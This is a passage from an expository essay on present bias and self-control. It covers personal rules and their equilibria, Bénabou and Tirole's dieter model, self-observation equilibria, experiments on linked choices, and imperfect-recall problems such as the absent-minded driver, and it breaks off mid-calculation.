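A person who distrusts her later instances might put her money where they cannot reach it. In *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, Laibson studied one such device, an asset that the consumer can sell only by starting the sale one period in advance. In the savings model, a locked account has a drawback because it also protects her wealth from the spending sprees she uses as threats.

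A lock raises the floor B, and saving in the model depends on the ratio of wealth to that floor. Suppose the poverty trap extends up to twice the floor and unlimited saving becomes possible at three times the floor. A person with a wealth of 70 and a floor of 20 has a ratio of 3.5, so she can save by following a rule. If she locks up enough to raise the floor to 40, her ratio falls to 1.75, which puts her in the trap, and she will spend everything she has not locked away.

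Someone with wealth of 30 and the same original floor has a ratio of 1.5 and is already in the trap. If she locks up enough to raise the floor to 30, she keeps the 30 and loses no self-control. The model therefore predicts that people near their credit limit will want locked accounts and that people well above it will avoid them, even when they want to save.

Bernheim and colleagues offer this to explain a puzzle. If present bias is common, many people should be willing to pay for commitment devices, but most of the evidence for such demand comes from poor households in developing countries. The explanation fits, but demand among richer people could also be weak because few of them have a serious present bias or notice that they have one. Researchers could in principle test the model against those alternatives, since its prediction concerns wealth relative to the credit limit.

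The paper suggests an account that stays locked until the saver reaches a target and then releases all the money. It would protect her while her own rules are too weak and let her threaten herself again once they are strong enough. In the basic model, a lock stops a poor person from spending her savings but may not lead her to deposit anything, and it would be better to let her choose each deposit one period ahead. The case for the target account therefore depends on a version of the model with unpredictable needs, such as medical bills, where committing to deposits in advance has a drawback.

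Easier credit has the opposite effect from a lock. It lowers the floor, which makes the consequences of a lapse worse. This helps some people escape the trap, but those who remain in it go deeper into debt. Bernheim and colleagues contrast this with Laibson's suggestion that easier credit may have reduced saving in the United States. His analysis uses Markov-perfect equilibria, which exclude rules that rely on the consequences of a lapse, so a larger credit line only adds temptation.

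### How many equilibria there are

The worker has at least two equilibria, and other present-biased agents can have far more. According to Bernheim and colleagues, Laibson proved in 1994 that if utility has no lower bound, a saver can in general sustain any feasible consumption path in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Theorists call this kind of result a *folk theorem*. Because there is no limit to how bad a period can be, some threat of near-starvation is severe enough to support almost any behaviour.

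Bernheim and colleagues (2013) call such threats "rather contrived and unrealistic" and exclude them by requiring the person to consume at least a tiny fraction of her wealth in every period. Their two thresholds therefore depend on this limit to self-punishment, which seems a reasonable assumption about people.

Removing threats does not always make the outcome unique. In a 2003 paper on saving under present bias, Krusell and Smith found a continuum of equilibria even when each instance bases its choice only on its current wealth. Two people with the same preferences and the same wealth may therefore save different amounts. In 2009, Vieille and Weibull gave more examples of multiple solutions under the same kind of discounting. But if there is a last step and no instance is ever indifferent between two actions, reasoning backward gives a single answer, as it did for the filmgoer.

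For some problems, all the instances agree on which equilibrium is best. *The Optimal Equilibrium for Time-Inconsistent Stopping Problems* (2017) studies agents who must decide when to stop a process, much as the filmgoer decides when to use the coupon, but with no final date. It shows that one subgame-perfect equilibrium can be at least as good as every other, whatever situation the agent is in. An agent in a worse equilibrium has coordinated badly, since no instance would lose if they all switched to the best one. The worker is in a similar position when it never works.

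### When an instance lasts no time

All these definitions assume that time comes in steps. If time is continuous, an instance that controls only a single moment cannot affect anything. A saver who changes her spending for one moment and then returns to her strategy ends up with the same wealth, so every strategy, even an absurd one, would pass the one-step test.

*Who Are I*, a survey by He and Zhou, explains the usual solution. The instance at time t takes an alternative action from t to t + ε, after which its successors return to the original strategy. Dividing the instance's gain by ε and letting ε shrink towards zero gives a rate of gain. The strategy is an equilibrium if this rate is not positive for any time, state or alternative action.

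In a continuous version of the work example, working could reduce the agent's payoff by 1 per unit of time and add 2 per unit of time one day later. If no other instance ever works, an instance that works for a span ε loses 0.1ε. This loss goes to zero as the span shrinks, but the rate of gain stays at −0.1, so "never work" passes the test because working is worse, not just because the span is short. The test is slightly lenient, since a strategy also passes when the rate is exactly zero, and the agent may then still be able to gain a little by departing from it for a short time.

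The standard definition also assumes that strategies depend only on the time and the current state, so the rule "always work, or never work again" qualifies only if the state includes a record of past lapses. Even without such rules, there can be many equilibria. Ekeland and Lazrak (2008), in *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent*, found many in a model of economic growth, each leading to a different long-run stock of capital.

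### Would the agent forgive itself?

The weakness of the rule "always work, or never work again" is that after a lapse every instance expects 0, although all of them could have 3.5 by going back to work. It would be natural for the worker to forgive itself and start again. But if it expects to be forgiven the next day, a lapse today is worth 3.6, more than the 3.5 from working, so it will lapse. If every instance reasons this way, the rule no longer keeps the worker working.

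Subgame perfection allows the rule because it requires only that no single instance could gain by deviating alone. A single instance cannot restart the work, since its effort would be wasted if its successors stayed idle. But these instances belong to one person, who might be able to reconsider the whole plan at once.

*Reconsideration-proofness* (Kocherlakota, 1996) proposed a stricter standard, which *A Computation Procedure for Reconsideration-Proof Equilibria* (Nozawa, 2015) states in three parts. First, a strategy must be subgame perfect. Second, it must give the same payoff after every history, because otherwise an agent at a worse history would switch to what it would have done at a better one. A strategy that meets these two conditions is *weakly* reconsideration-proof. Third, to be *strongly* reconsideration-proof, it must give a payoff at least as high as that of any other weakly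 reconsideration-proof strategy.

If the worker can only work fully or not at all, "never work" is the only weakly reconsideration-proof strategy, so it is also strongly reconsideration-proof. It gives 0 after every history. "Always work, or never work again" fails because it gives 3.5 before a lapse and 0 afterwards. The rule with the one-day penalty fails because it gives 3.5 on an ordinary day and 3.6 on a penalty day, so an instance on an ordinary day would rather treat it as a penalty day. Working every day regardless of history would give 3.5 after every history, but it is not subgame perfect, because an instance could get 3.6 by skipping work.

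The conclusion changes if the worker can also make partial efforts, with burden and reward proportional to effort. Suppose each instance falls short of full effort by two ninths of the previous instance's shortfall. After a completely idle day, the worker makes 78 percent of a full effort, then 95 percent, then 99 percent. An instance that takes the whole day off avoids a loss of 0.1, but the reduced efforts that follow lower its payoff by exactly 0.1. Every instance therefore gets 3.5, whatever it does and whatever happened before.

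By the method Nozawa describes, 3.5 is also the highest payoff that can stay the same after every history. The gradual rule is therefore strongly reconsideration-proof, and "never work" no longer is. But under the gradual rule each instance is exactly indifferent between working and skipping, so it has no positive reason to keep to the rule.

Asheim (1997) also argued that consistent planning requires more than subgame perfection. He based his refinement on Joseph Greenberg's theory of social situations and applied the same concept to a single person's plans and to agreements between people. Frug and Gavan explain that in this kind of refinement, a set of acceptable plans must be stable in two ways. Nobody would abandon a plan in the set for another in the set, and for any plan outside the set, somebody would switch to one inside it.

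Ales and Sleet (2014) develop the idea in *Revision proofness*, requiring strategies to withstand joint departures by several players. In a simple version for the worker, a new plan proposed by one instance succeeds only if every later instance that has to change its action gains from it. "Never work" fails this test because all instances gain by switching to steady work with the one-day penalty. "Always work, or never work again" fails after a lapse for the same reason.

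The rule with the one-day penalty survives joint reconsideration. An instance that wants to skip work would need tomorrow's instance to forgive it and work, which would give tomorrow's instance at most 3.5. Imposing the penalty gives it 3.6, so it refuses. Steady work can therefore survive if the worker chooses the right punishment, even though the harshest one fails. This agrees with Ales and Sleet, who find that a path is not revision-proof if it depends on punishments worse than some available alternative. They also find that in an important class of games, carefully designed responses to departures can protect many paths, and sometimes all of them.

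In a supplement to their 2015 article, Bernheim and colleagues answer the objection. An agent may treat trying to cancel a punishment as another lapse, which would undermine its other rules too. They suggest that an agent can freely revise a rule only for later periods, because otherwise it could not tell a revision from an excuse. Under this restriction, a one-period spree followed by the best available future leaves nothing to revise. The worker's one-day penalty survives this restriction for the same reason, but its gradual rule does not, because a worker who has just lapsed could improve on it by planning full effort from tomorrow.

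The 2015 article calls optimal self-control "immune to self-renegotiation", which is true under that restriction but not under Kocherlakota's standard. Which one applies depends on what a person can do when she reconsiders. The one-day penalty will restrain her if she can change only her plans for later, but not if she can start afresh at any moment as though the past had never happened.

Frug and Gavan show that one such refinement, a form of revision-proofness, can be well defined for games with a last step but inconsistent for games that go on forever. When the refinements work, they tend to count against the bad equilibria. In Ekeland and Lazrak's growth model, a local version of the test rules out some of the equilibria with little capital, because decision makers in the distant future would all agree to move to an equilibrium with slightly more.

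### Rules in a life that ends

The rules discussed so far also depend on there always being another day. Suppose the worker knows that day 10,000 is the last on which it can make an effort. On that day an effort is worth −0.1, so the worker skips. The instance on day 9,999 knows that its successor will skip whatever it does, so it skips too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier day. For any fixed number of days, "never work" is the only subgame-perfect outcome as long as β is below 5/9.

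Bernheim and colleagues reply that this criticism applies to every analysis of games without an end, and they mention three answers from theorists. One is to assume that players ignore very small gains. In the work example, an instance never gains more than 0.1 by skipping. If all instances ignore gains of that size, they can work through the last day. "Never work" also remains stable under this assumption, so the good outcome is possible but not guaranteed.

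Another answer applies when the final part of the game has more than one stable outcome. Later instances can then punish an earlier lapse by choosing the worse outcome. This does not help the worker, who has only one best action on the last day, but it could help someone whose last instances are indifferent between options that matter to earlier ones.

The remaining answer is that people do not know which day will be their last. If the worker has the same chance of reaching another day each time, that chance multiplies δ. With β at 0.5, the threat of permanent idleness still motivates work as long as the chance is at least about 74 percent. Bernheim and colleagues cite work on games in which the chance of continuing falls towards zero without ever reaching it. That would not keep this worker working, because once the chance had fallen below 74 percent for good, no instance would work and,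 by backward reasoning, no earlier instance would either.

An uncertain end therefore protects the worker's rule only if the end never becomes too likely. A person might still keep the rule for most of her life if she doesn't reason back from an end that is decades away. She would then keep it because her foresight is limited, just as the naive filmgoer holds out longer than the sophisticated one.

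## A dieter who learns about himself from his lapses

The worker in the last section knows how impatient it is, so it learns nothing from a lapse. The lapse leads to idleness only because all the instances expect it to, and they could in principle agree to overlook it. But if a person is unsure of his own willpower, a lapse is evidence about what he will do next time, and it remains evidence even if he would like to forgive himself.

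### Today's choice as a test case

George Ainslie, from whom Bernheim and colleagues took the idea of the personal rule, calls this mechanism *recursive self-prediction*. In *Willpower with and without effort* (2021), he explains that a person predicts his later choices from his present one, and the prediction affects what he chooses now. A dieter who is offered chocolate treats his choice as a test case. If he eats the chocolate, he expects to eat it next time too, and loses much of what he hoped to gain from the diet. Ainslie calls this relationship between the dieter's successive instances *intertemporal bargaining*. He compares it to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting, although both would do better if both cooperated.

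The stakes depend on how people discount a series of rewards. In *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control* (Ainslie, 2012), a reward of size A at delay D has a present value of A/(1 + kD), where k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1 and, every two steps, a person can choose between 6 immediately and 10 one step later.

| Number of choices in the series | Value of always taking the 6 | Value of always waiting for the 10 |
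|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 9.2 | 9.17 |
| 4 | 10.06 | 10.42 |

A person takes the 6 when considering one choice but prefers to wait when he must settle four at once. Under exponential discounting, the length of the series would make no difference, because both rewards in each later pair would shrink by the same proportion.

Seeing the whole series is not enough to make a person wait, though. The most attractive plan, worth 11.42, is to take the 6 today and wait on the three later occasions. He will reject it only if he believes that taking the 6 today shows what he will do later.

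Ainslie supports this with a thought experiment. An angel tells a smoker who is trying to quit that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does now. Refusing a cigarette today then seems pointless. If the angel instead says that she will never smoke again after today, one cigarette seems harmless. She has a reason to refuse only if her future smoking is in doubt, and Ainslie concludes that today's cigarette matters as a precedent. But the angel's promise would also cancel any physical effect of the cigarette on her later smoking. The thought experiment shows that today's cigarette matters because of its effect on later smoking, but not how that effect comes about.

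An experiment with alcohol distinguishes better between the two explanations. Many recovering alcoholics believe that a single drink causes irresistible craving for biological reasons. According to Ainslie, Maisto, Lauerman and Adesso showed in 1977 that craving followed the belief that one had drunk alcohol, not the alcohol itself. Psychologists have also described dieters, smokers and binge eaters who suddenly lose confidence after a first lapse, and call this the *abstinence violation effect*.

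Recursive self-prediction also works with the simpler present-bias formula. With β at 0.5 and δ at 1, two choices are enough to favor waiting, because taking the 6 twice is worth 9 and waiting twice is worth 10. But Ainslie objects to that formula because it allows preferences to reverse only when a reward becomes immediate. He reports that people who preferred $50 in one year to $100 in three often lost that preference when both payments came three years later, even though neither payment was immediate in either case.

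### Starting a diet and keeping to it

Bénabou and Tirole's *Willpower and Personal Rules* (2004) turns Ainslie's idea into a model of a person who learns about his willpower from what he remembers doing. The model has two periods, which can stand for two days in a dieter's life.

Each morning he can eat as usual, which gives him an immediate pleasure of 1, or start a diet. If he starts, he faces a craving in the afternoon. Holding out causes him a discomfort of 4 and brings later benefits of 10. Giving in causes no discomfort and brings later benefits of 2, since half a day of dieting is better than none. Rewards on the second day count 0.9 times as much as rewards on the first.

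Both instances that act each day are biased toward the present. The morning instance multiplies everything after the morning by γ (gamma), which is 0.25. The afternoon instance multiplies everything after the craving by β, which is 1 if the dieter is a strong type and 0.47 if he is a weak type.

The dieter learns his type only when he feels the craving, and by the next morning he no longer knows it. Bénabou and Tirole defend this assumption of forgetting by citing evidence that people remember hunger, pain and craving poorly once the feeling has passed. He can still remember what he did. If he gave in, he recalls the lapse with probability 0.8, and if he doesn't recall it, he cannot tell that day from a day when he held out. His *confidence* is the probability he assigns to being strong.

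On the second afternoon no later choice depends on what he does. The strong type compares 10 − 4 = 6 with 2 and holds out. The weak type compares 0.47 × 10 − 4 = 0.7 with 0.47 × 2 = 0.94 and gives in. That morning, with confidence ρ (rho), the diet is therefore worth

0.25·[6ρ + 2(1 − ρ)].

Eating as usual is worth 1, the same as starting the diet when ρ is 0.5. If the dieter's confidence is lower than that, he does not start. The evening before, he would have wanted to start even if he were certain to give in, because starting would still have been worth 2 to him. The distrust is reasonable for the morning instance, but it prevents the dieter from starting a diet he wanted to start the day before.

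### What a clean record proves

On the first afternoon the weak type has a reason to hold out, because a recalled lapse would make him give up the next day. Holding out would lose him 0.24. If a clean record were certain to lead to another attempt, it would also gain him 0.47 × 0.9 × 0.8 × (2 − 1), or about 0.34, so he would hold out.

How much a clean record proves depends on how often weak types hold out. Bénabou and Tirole look for a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, in which every instance chooses its best action given its beliefs, and uses the rules of probability to derive those beliefs from the strategies and what it recalls.

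Suppose 100 dieters have a confidence of 0.4, and 40 of them are strong and 60 weak. If all the weak ones held out, everyone would have a clean record, so confidence would stay at 0.4 and nobody would start again. The weak would then have had no reason to hold out. If all the weak ones gave in, 12 of them would forget their lapse. Those 12 and the 40 strong dieters would remember a clean record, which would raise their confidence to 0.77 and make another attempt certain, so a weak dieter would rather have held out.

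The equilibrium lies between these cases. Of the 60 weak dieters, 35 hold out (a probability of about 0.58) and 25 give in, 20 of whom recall it. The 35 who hold out, the 5 who forget their lapse and the 40 strong dieters all have clean records, so a clean record raises confidence to exactly 0.5. At that level, the next morning's instance is indifferent about starting the diet and does so with a probability of about 0.71. This reduces the weak type's gain from a clean record to 0.24, which makes him indifferent between holding out and giving in.

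Bénabou and Tirole's Proposition 1 states the result for every level of initial confidence. With these numbers it gives three ranges.

| Initial confidence | First day | Second day |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.22 | Does not start | Does not start |
| About 0.22 to 0.5 | Starts; the strong type holds out, and the weak type does so with a probability that rises from about 0.1 to 1 | Starts with probability 0.71 if he recalls no lapse, and never if he recalls one |
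| Above 0.5 | Starts; both types hold out | Starts; only the strong type holds out |

A dieter who recalls a lapse stops trying, because only a weak type ever gives in. One lapse lowers his confidence that he is strong from 0.4 to 0, and he knows that he would give in again. Bénabou and Tirole chose a model with learning partly because the instances could renegotiate in a model that relies only on punishment, whereas here the lapse has changed what the dieter believes about himself.

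A dieter who recalls a lapse is right to distrust himself, but one in the lowest range of confidence may be wrong to. A strong dieter whose confidence is 0.2 would hold out every time, and if he knew this, even his morning instance would value the diet at 1.5 and start it. He never starts, so he never feels the craving that would show him his strength. Like the agent that wrongly feared its successors' punishment, he behaves in a way that keeps him from discovering his mistake.

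Holding out leaves the dieter's type unchanged, but it changes what he remembers, and that memory determines whether he tries again. So when he holds out to improve his opinion of himself, he is not confusing a sign with a cause. Subjects did confuse the two in an experiment by Quattrone and Tversky that Bénabou and Tirole recount. They kept one hand in very cold water. Those who thought that tolerating the pain was a sign of a good heart condition held out longer, and those who thought it was a sign of a bad one stopped sooner, although neither group could change their hearts this way.

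### Diaries, parents and reputations

A lapse deters the dieter only if he may recall it later, so a better memory strengthens his will. If he recalled every lapse, the weak type would hold out with a probability of 0.67. If he recalled fewer than about 57 percent of them, the weak type would always give in. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that people improve their recall by keeping a diary or by putting money for different purposes into separate envelopes.

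In the model, a dieter doesn't have to write down a lapse he would prefer to forget. He makes an entry if he held out and leaves the page blank if he gave in, because a convincing lie takes more effort than it is worth. The next morning he reads the blank page as a lapse. Bénabou and Tirole prove that, for a suitable range of costs, this makes the dieter hold out more often on the first day and start more often on the second.

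Outside control can produce good behaviour without producing confidence. Suppose strict parents force all 100 dieters to hold out on the first day. This prevents 25 lapses, but the dieters learn nothing about themselves. Their confidence stays at 0.4 and none starts on the second day, whereas about 57 would have started if left alone. Judged without the two present biases, the prevented lapses are worth 100 units and the lost attempts about 153, so the control does more harm than good. Below a confidence of about 0.36, it does more good than harm, because too many dieters left alone would give in or never start. Above 0.5 it makes no difference, because everyone would have held out anyway.

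Reputation is also central to a 2025 model by de Font-Reaulx, which *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* summarises. In a repeated game, a "night" version of an agent keeps the "day" version's commitments in order to build a reputation. The post points out that the same two players return every round, although each round represents a different day. A night instance that acted only once and cared only about that night would have no use for a reputation. Bénabou and Tirole's afternoon instance also acts only once, but it cares about what the dieter will get tomorrow, so it has a reason to protect his confidence.

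The post's broader objection to such models is that a recovering alcoholic does not experience her sobriety as a way to influence predictions about herself. Sobriety has become part of her identity, which drinking would threaten. Ainslie can accept this description, because he thinks a person may see what is at stake as self-esteem, good character or a relationship with God, without being aware of any self-prediction. The two accounts differ more clearly on what happens after a drink. If her identity rests on her record, one lapse should weaken it, as the abstinence violation effect suggests.

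### Rules that are too strict

The fear of looking weak to oneself can also produce too much self-control. Bénabou and Tirole show this by varying how hard it is to hold out. Suppose resisting the craving subtracts 4 from the dieter's payoff on three days out of four, but 9 on the fourth, when he is ill or a host has prepared a special dessert. Holding out on the hard day is worth only 10 − 9 = 1, while giving in is worth 2, so even a strong dieter would do better to give in.

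Suppose also that the weak type's β is 0.4, so low that he always gives in, and that the dieter remembers every lapse. A strong dieter now expects 5 from a day of dieting, and the confidence he needs to start on the second day rises from a half to two thirds.

A strong dieter holds out on a hard day if he will later take any lapse as proof of weakness. He loses 1 that day but keeps the second day worth 5 instead of 1, a gain of 3.6 after discounting. Bénabou and Tirole call this rule compulsive because it makes the strong type refuse the dessert but doesn't restrain the weak type. They distinguish it from a "bright line", which also allows no excuses but makes the weak type hold out on ordinary days.

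The alternative is to forgive lapses on hard days. If both types give in on such days, and the dieter remembers which days were hard, he learns nothing from giving in and his confidence doesn't change. A dieter with a confidence of 0.8 can then eat the dessert and start again the next morning. The strict rule is also stable for him, because if he expects to judge a lapse harshly, he is right to fear one. Both types prefer the forgiving rule, so the strict one is a self-distrusting equilibrium.

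A dieter with a confidence of 0.5 doesn't have this choice. A forgiven lapse would leave his confidence at 0.5, too low for another attempt, so a strong dieter holds out to prove himself, however hard that is. Low confidence therefore makes compulsive rules more likely. Unreliable excuses have the same effect. If the dieter can't tell later whether the day was really hard, a lapse lowers a confidence of 0.8 to 0.5, because weak types give in four times as often as strong ones. He would need to start with a confidence of about 0.89 to forgive himself safely.

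Some people seem to find their own rules too strict. Bénabou and Tirole cite experiments in which Kivetz and Simonson offered subjects a choice of prizes for a lottery. About a quarter chose a treat, such as a massage or a gourmet meal, over cash of equal or greater value. When the alternative was credit toward grocery bills, 92 percent took the cash. Those who chose the treat said they would otherwise have spent the money on something sensible. The experiments support the claim that rules can be too strict, but they do not show that low confidence is the cause. Charlie, who would not go to bed after a lax day, may have been following a rule that was too strict.

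*On Defecting On Yourself*, an online post about self-trust, describes its author's occasional compulsion to check all past work as though a stranger had done it. The post compares this to a person who fears poison and tests every meal. Each test is a small burden, but a lifetime of them is a large one. The person would most like to test this meal and never worry again, but if he tests this one, he will expect to test the next. According to the post, he must therefore always test or never test.

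This is a conflict between instances only if each one gives extra weight to being reassured today. If a test is worth the trouble today, and the risk and trouble are the same tomorrow, it is worth it tomorrow too, and every instance can agree to keep testing. A person who wants to test today but wants his later instances to stop is present-biased about relief from his fear.

A commenter rejects the picture of competing selves, arguing that today's self and tomorrow's should no more be in conflict than a person's left and right hands, and that a decision is simply what one does when the time comes. This is right about instances that share a goal. But the discussion also includes the concession that a person can live this way only if he is already a coherent agent, or close to one. For someone whose morning and evening instances want different things, the reply describes the result of self-trust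 but not how to acquire it.

### Blaming the cigarettes

Bénabou and Tirole's dieter forgets his motives but draws correct conclusions from what he remembers. In *Misinterpreting Yourself*, Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2025) study a person who also forgets his motives but refuses to doubt his willpower. He remembers his actions but explains them as if he were more patient than he is.

Suppose a smoker's enjoyment of cigarettes varies around an average of 10. Each day he estimates it by averaging his present feeling and his long-run belief about how much he enjoys smoking. He then multiplies the future harm, which is 8, by the weight he gives to the future, and subtracts the result from his estimate to get the number of cigarettes he smokes. He believes he gives the future a weight of 0.75, but the weight is really 0.5.

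At first he is right about how much he enjoys smoking, and he expects to smoke 10 − 6 = 4 cigarettes a day on average. He smokes 10 − 4 = 6. Since he is sure he cares about his health, he concludes he must enjoy smoking more than he thought. This new belief makes him smoke more. In the end he believes his average enjoyment is 14, so his average estimate is 12 and he smokes 12 − 4 = 8. He also predicts 14 − 6 = 8, so his record gives him no reason to change his mind. Heidhues and colleagues call such a belief a *self-observation equilibrium*. An equally impatient smoker who knew his own impatience would smoke 6.

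This smoker has the opposite problem to the dieter who never starts. His record should make him distrust himself, but he concludes that he smokes because he enjoys it so much. The mistake shows only when something changes. If he learns that the harm is 12 instead of 8, he expects to cut down to 5 a day but only gets down to 6. He explains the difference by deciding that he enjoys smoking even more than he thought, and eventually goes back up to 7. For similar reasons, Heidhues and colleagues expect a dieter who has failed on several diets to mispredict how he will do on a new one.

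Accurate predictions are therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge. Economists usually treat a person as sophisticated if he correctly predicts what he will do, but the smoker passes this test without understanding himself. Heidhues and colleagues call this "apparent sophistication". They acknowledge that nobody has tested for it directly, but think it fits data on experienced payday-loan borrowers, who misjudged how they would respond to a change in incentives.

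The same mistake can occasionally help. A person who keeps putting off work may conclude that he is usually very busy. An average day then seems quiet to him, so he gets some work done. Heidhues and colleagues show that he may even end up behaving like someone with no present bias, though only under particular assumptions.

### Experiments on linked choices

If people treat a choice as a precedent, telling them they will face the same choice again should make them more patient. Bénabou and Tirole describe a 2001 experiment in which Kirby and Guastello tested this. Kirby and Guastello used computerised auctions to find, for each participant, two sums of money that produced a preference reversal. The participant preferred the smaller sum today to the larger one in six days, but preferred the larger sum in 16 days to the smaller one in 10 days.

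Participants then faced the immediate version of the choice again. The experimenters truthfully told them that they would face it again after 10, 20, 30 and 40 days and could choose differently each time. In this condition, 33 percent switched to the larger, later reward. When the experimenters added that the present choice was the best indication of how participants would choose every time, 46 percent switched, but the sample was too small for the difference to be significant. When participants had to make one choice for the whole series, 84 percent switched.

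The last figure shows that most participants preferred the patient series when they could bind themselves to it. As Bénabou and Tirole note, it is not evidence about precedents, because nobody had to predict a later choice. The 33 percent is better evidence for Ainslie, since only the participants' own expectations linked the choices, but two thirds still took the smaller sum.

Another experiment found the opposite effect. Khan and Dhar (2007), in *Where There Is a Way, Is There a Will?*, offered 80 students a free film rental, with a choice between serious films and light entertainment. Of the students who expected only one choice, 57.5 percent chose a light film, compared with 80 percent of those who knew they would choose again the following week. Khan and Dhar explain that the students expected to choose something more worthy next time and so felt less guilty about indulging now. In a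 separate experiment, they found that people were too optimistic about how virtuously they would choose later.

The two results are compatible if the effect of a series depends on how people expect to choose later. Someone who believes that this week's choice predicts next week's has more at stake, while someone who expects to do better next week has an excuse to give in now. Khan and Dhar's students chose the equivalent of the plan worth 11.42 in the earlier example, which allows one exception now and calls for patience afterwards. But without independent evidence about what people expect, a theory that fits both results could explain any outcome.

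Ainslie's 2021 review describes an experiment by Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann in which 200 adults performed long, boring tasks on two occasions a week apart. The participants stated how much work they intended to do and how much they thought they would really do. Before the first task, they also said how they expected to revise these figures before the second. They showed little awareness that their behaviour on the first task could help predict their behaviour on the second. Ainslie replies that nobody had asked them to control themselves, so they probably did not regard their intentions as resolutions. He may be right, but his theory still lacks the direct evidence the experiment was meant to provide. He also concedes that the results of studies on linked choices, including his own 2010 study with Hofmeyr and others, are not "dramatic", and notes that the series of choices were short and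 the rewards small.

Critics of the theory have pointed out this lack of evidence. Ainslie quotes Duckworth and colleagues, who wrote in 2019 that they knew of no recent empirical research on personal rules as a self-control strategy for students. They and other psychologists regard good habits as an effortless alternative to willpower. Ainslie answers that a habit such as daily exercise feels effortless only because the person no longer doubts that he will keep it. He cites research by Dar and colleagues in which Orthodox Jews who never smoke on the Sabbath reported no urge to smoke that day, although they had strong urges at other times.

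Looking at what happens after a missed day could test the disagreement. A person who always dresses in the same order can change the order once without consequence. According to Ainslie, skipping a run for no good reason makes the next run harder to begin, but skipping it because of a storm does not. If habit were only repetition, the reason for the missed day should make no difference.

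## A driver who cannot remember the last junction

Bénabou and Tirole's dieter forgets how his craving felt but usually remembers whether he gave in. An agent with imperfect recall may not even know what its earlier instances did. Its instances can then get stuck distrusting one another even though they all want the same thing, predict one another correctly and make no threats.

### A hidden effort

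Suppose a task has two steps, each handled by a different instance of the agent. Working at either step subtracts 1 from the total payoff, and working at both adds 3 at the end. Both instances care about the total, which is 1 if both work, −1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does.

If the second instance sees what the first one did, the agent completes the task. After a first effort, a second one subtracts 1 from the payoff and adds 3, so the second instance works. The first instance can predict this, so it works too.

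If the second instance cannot see the first one's choice, the agent may never begin. When each instance expects the other to be idle, working alone would achieve nothing and lower its payoff by 1, so both stay idle. This is a *strict* equilibrium, meaning each instance would do worse by changing only its own action, though both would prefer the outcome in which both work.

The earlier proof that shared goals lead to the best outcome does not apply here, because it assumes that every instance knows the history. The second instance would finish the task if it knew the first had begun it. But unlike the pedestrian in the middle of the street, who could see where he was, the second instance cannot tell whether the task has been started.

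If an instance expects the other to work with probability q, working adds 3q to its reward on average and subtracts 1 for the effort, so it should work if q is at least 1/3. Occasional slips are not enough to make working worthwhile. If each instance works by mistake one time in a hundred, a deliberate effort by the other still loses 0.97 on average. Longer tasks need more trust. With ten hidden steps and a reward of 15, which is the same reward per effort, an instance should work only if it expects each of the other nine to work with a probability of at least 0.74.

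A fairly unreliable record is enough to remove the distrust in the two-step task. Suppose the first instance leaves a note saying what it did, and the second finds the note with probability r. Even if the second would do nothing without the note, the first instance's work leads to a finished task with probability r and is wasted otherwise, so it is worth r − (1 − r) = 2r − 1. If the second instance finds the note more than half of the time, the first one works regardless of what it expects the second to do without the note. The second then has good reason to work even when it finds no note.

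Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, give a similar example. An agent chooses left or right, forgets its choice, and chooses again. It gets 2 for going right both times, 1 for going left both times, and nothing for a mismatch. Going left twice is stable because an instance that expects the other to go left should do the same. They point out that in such games a stable outcome can be arbitrarily bad compared with the best one. If the reward in the two-step task rises from 3 to 300, the best outcome rises to 298, but idleness is still an equilibrium and still brings 0. That equilibrium becomes much more fragile, though, since an instance should now work if it thinks there is even a 1 in 300 chance that the other will.

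### The absent-minded driver

The instances in the two-step task know which step they are at. In a more extreme kind of forgetting, an agent may face the same situation twice without knowing whether it has been there before. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, call this *absentmindedness* and illustrate it with a man in a bar planning his drive home.

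A driver has to take the second exit from a highway to get home, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and if he misses both exits he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The junctions look alike, he will not remember whether he has already passed one, and he has no device to keep track.

A fixed rule can never get him home, since he will do the same thing at both junctions. Always leaving brings 0 and always driving on brings 1. He does better by choosing at random. If he drives on with probability p at each junction, the trip is worth

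4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

on average. This is highest when p is 2/3, which makes the trip worth 4/3.

Piccione and Rubinstein's paradox arises when the driver reaches a junction and reconsiders his plan. Suppose he cannot randomise and has planned to drive on at every junction. He is equally likely to be at either junction, so leaving would bring 2 on average, more than the 1 he gets from driving on. He wants to abandon the plan although his preferences have not changed and he always knew he would reach a junction.

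Randomising does not remove the conflict. If he follows the best rule on 90 trips, he reaches the first junction 90 times and the second 60 times, so at any junction he should assign probability 0.6 to being at the first. If he could now choose a new rule for this junction and any later one, he would drive on with probability 1/3 instead of 2/3.

But perhaps he can choose only what to do at the junction in front of him. Suppose he assumes he will follow the 2/3 rule at any other junction. Leaving brings 4 if he is at the second junction and 0 if he is at the first, for an average of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Driving on brings 1 at the second junction. At the first, it brings a one-third chance of home and a two-thirds chance of the motel, for an average of 2. Overall, driving on also averages 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from the rule.

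Piccione and Rubinstein call this the *modified multiselves approach*. It treats the driver at each junction as a separate instance that controls only its own action. A rule is a *multiselves equilibrium* if no instance can gain by changing its action when it expects every other instance to follow the rule. With these payoffs, 2/3 is the only such rule.

In *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997), Aumann, Hart and Perry regard the matter as settled, because the driver's considerations at the bar and on the road differ but don't contradict each other. Piccione and Rubinstein were less sure. Their survey of the replies, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), lists several approaches that recommend the 2/3 rule and another, described by Barton Lipman, that recommends driving on with a probability of only 4/9. In the approach Lipman described, the driver assumes that the rule he picks at a junction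 will also govern any later one. Judged from the bar, the 4/9 rule is worth about 1.19, less than the 4/3 he could get from the 2/3 rule.

### A driver who always leaves

The original driver's only stable rule is also the best one, so he cannot get stuck with a worse one. Different payoffs can make this possible, for example if home is now at the end of the highway and worth 3, the first exit leads to a tolerable motel worth 1, and the second leads to the disastrous area worth 0.

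If he drives on with probability p at each junction, the trip is worth

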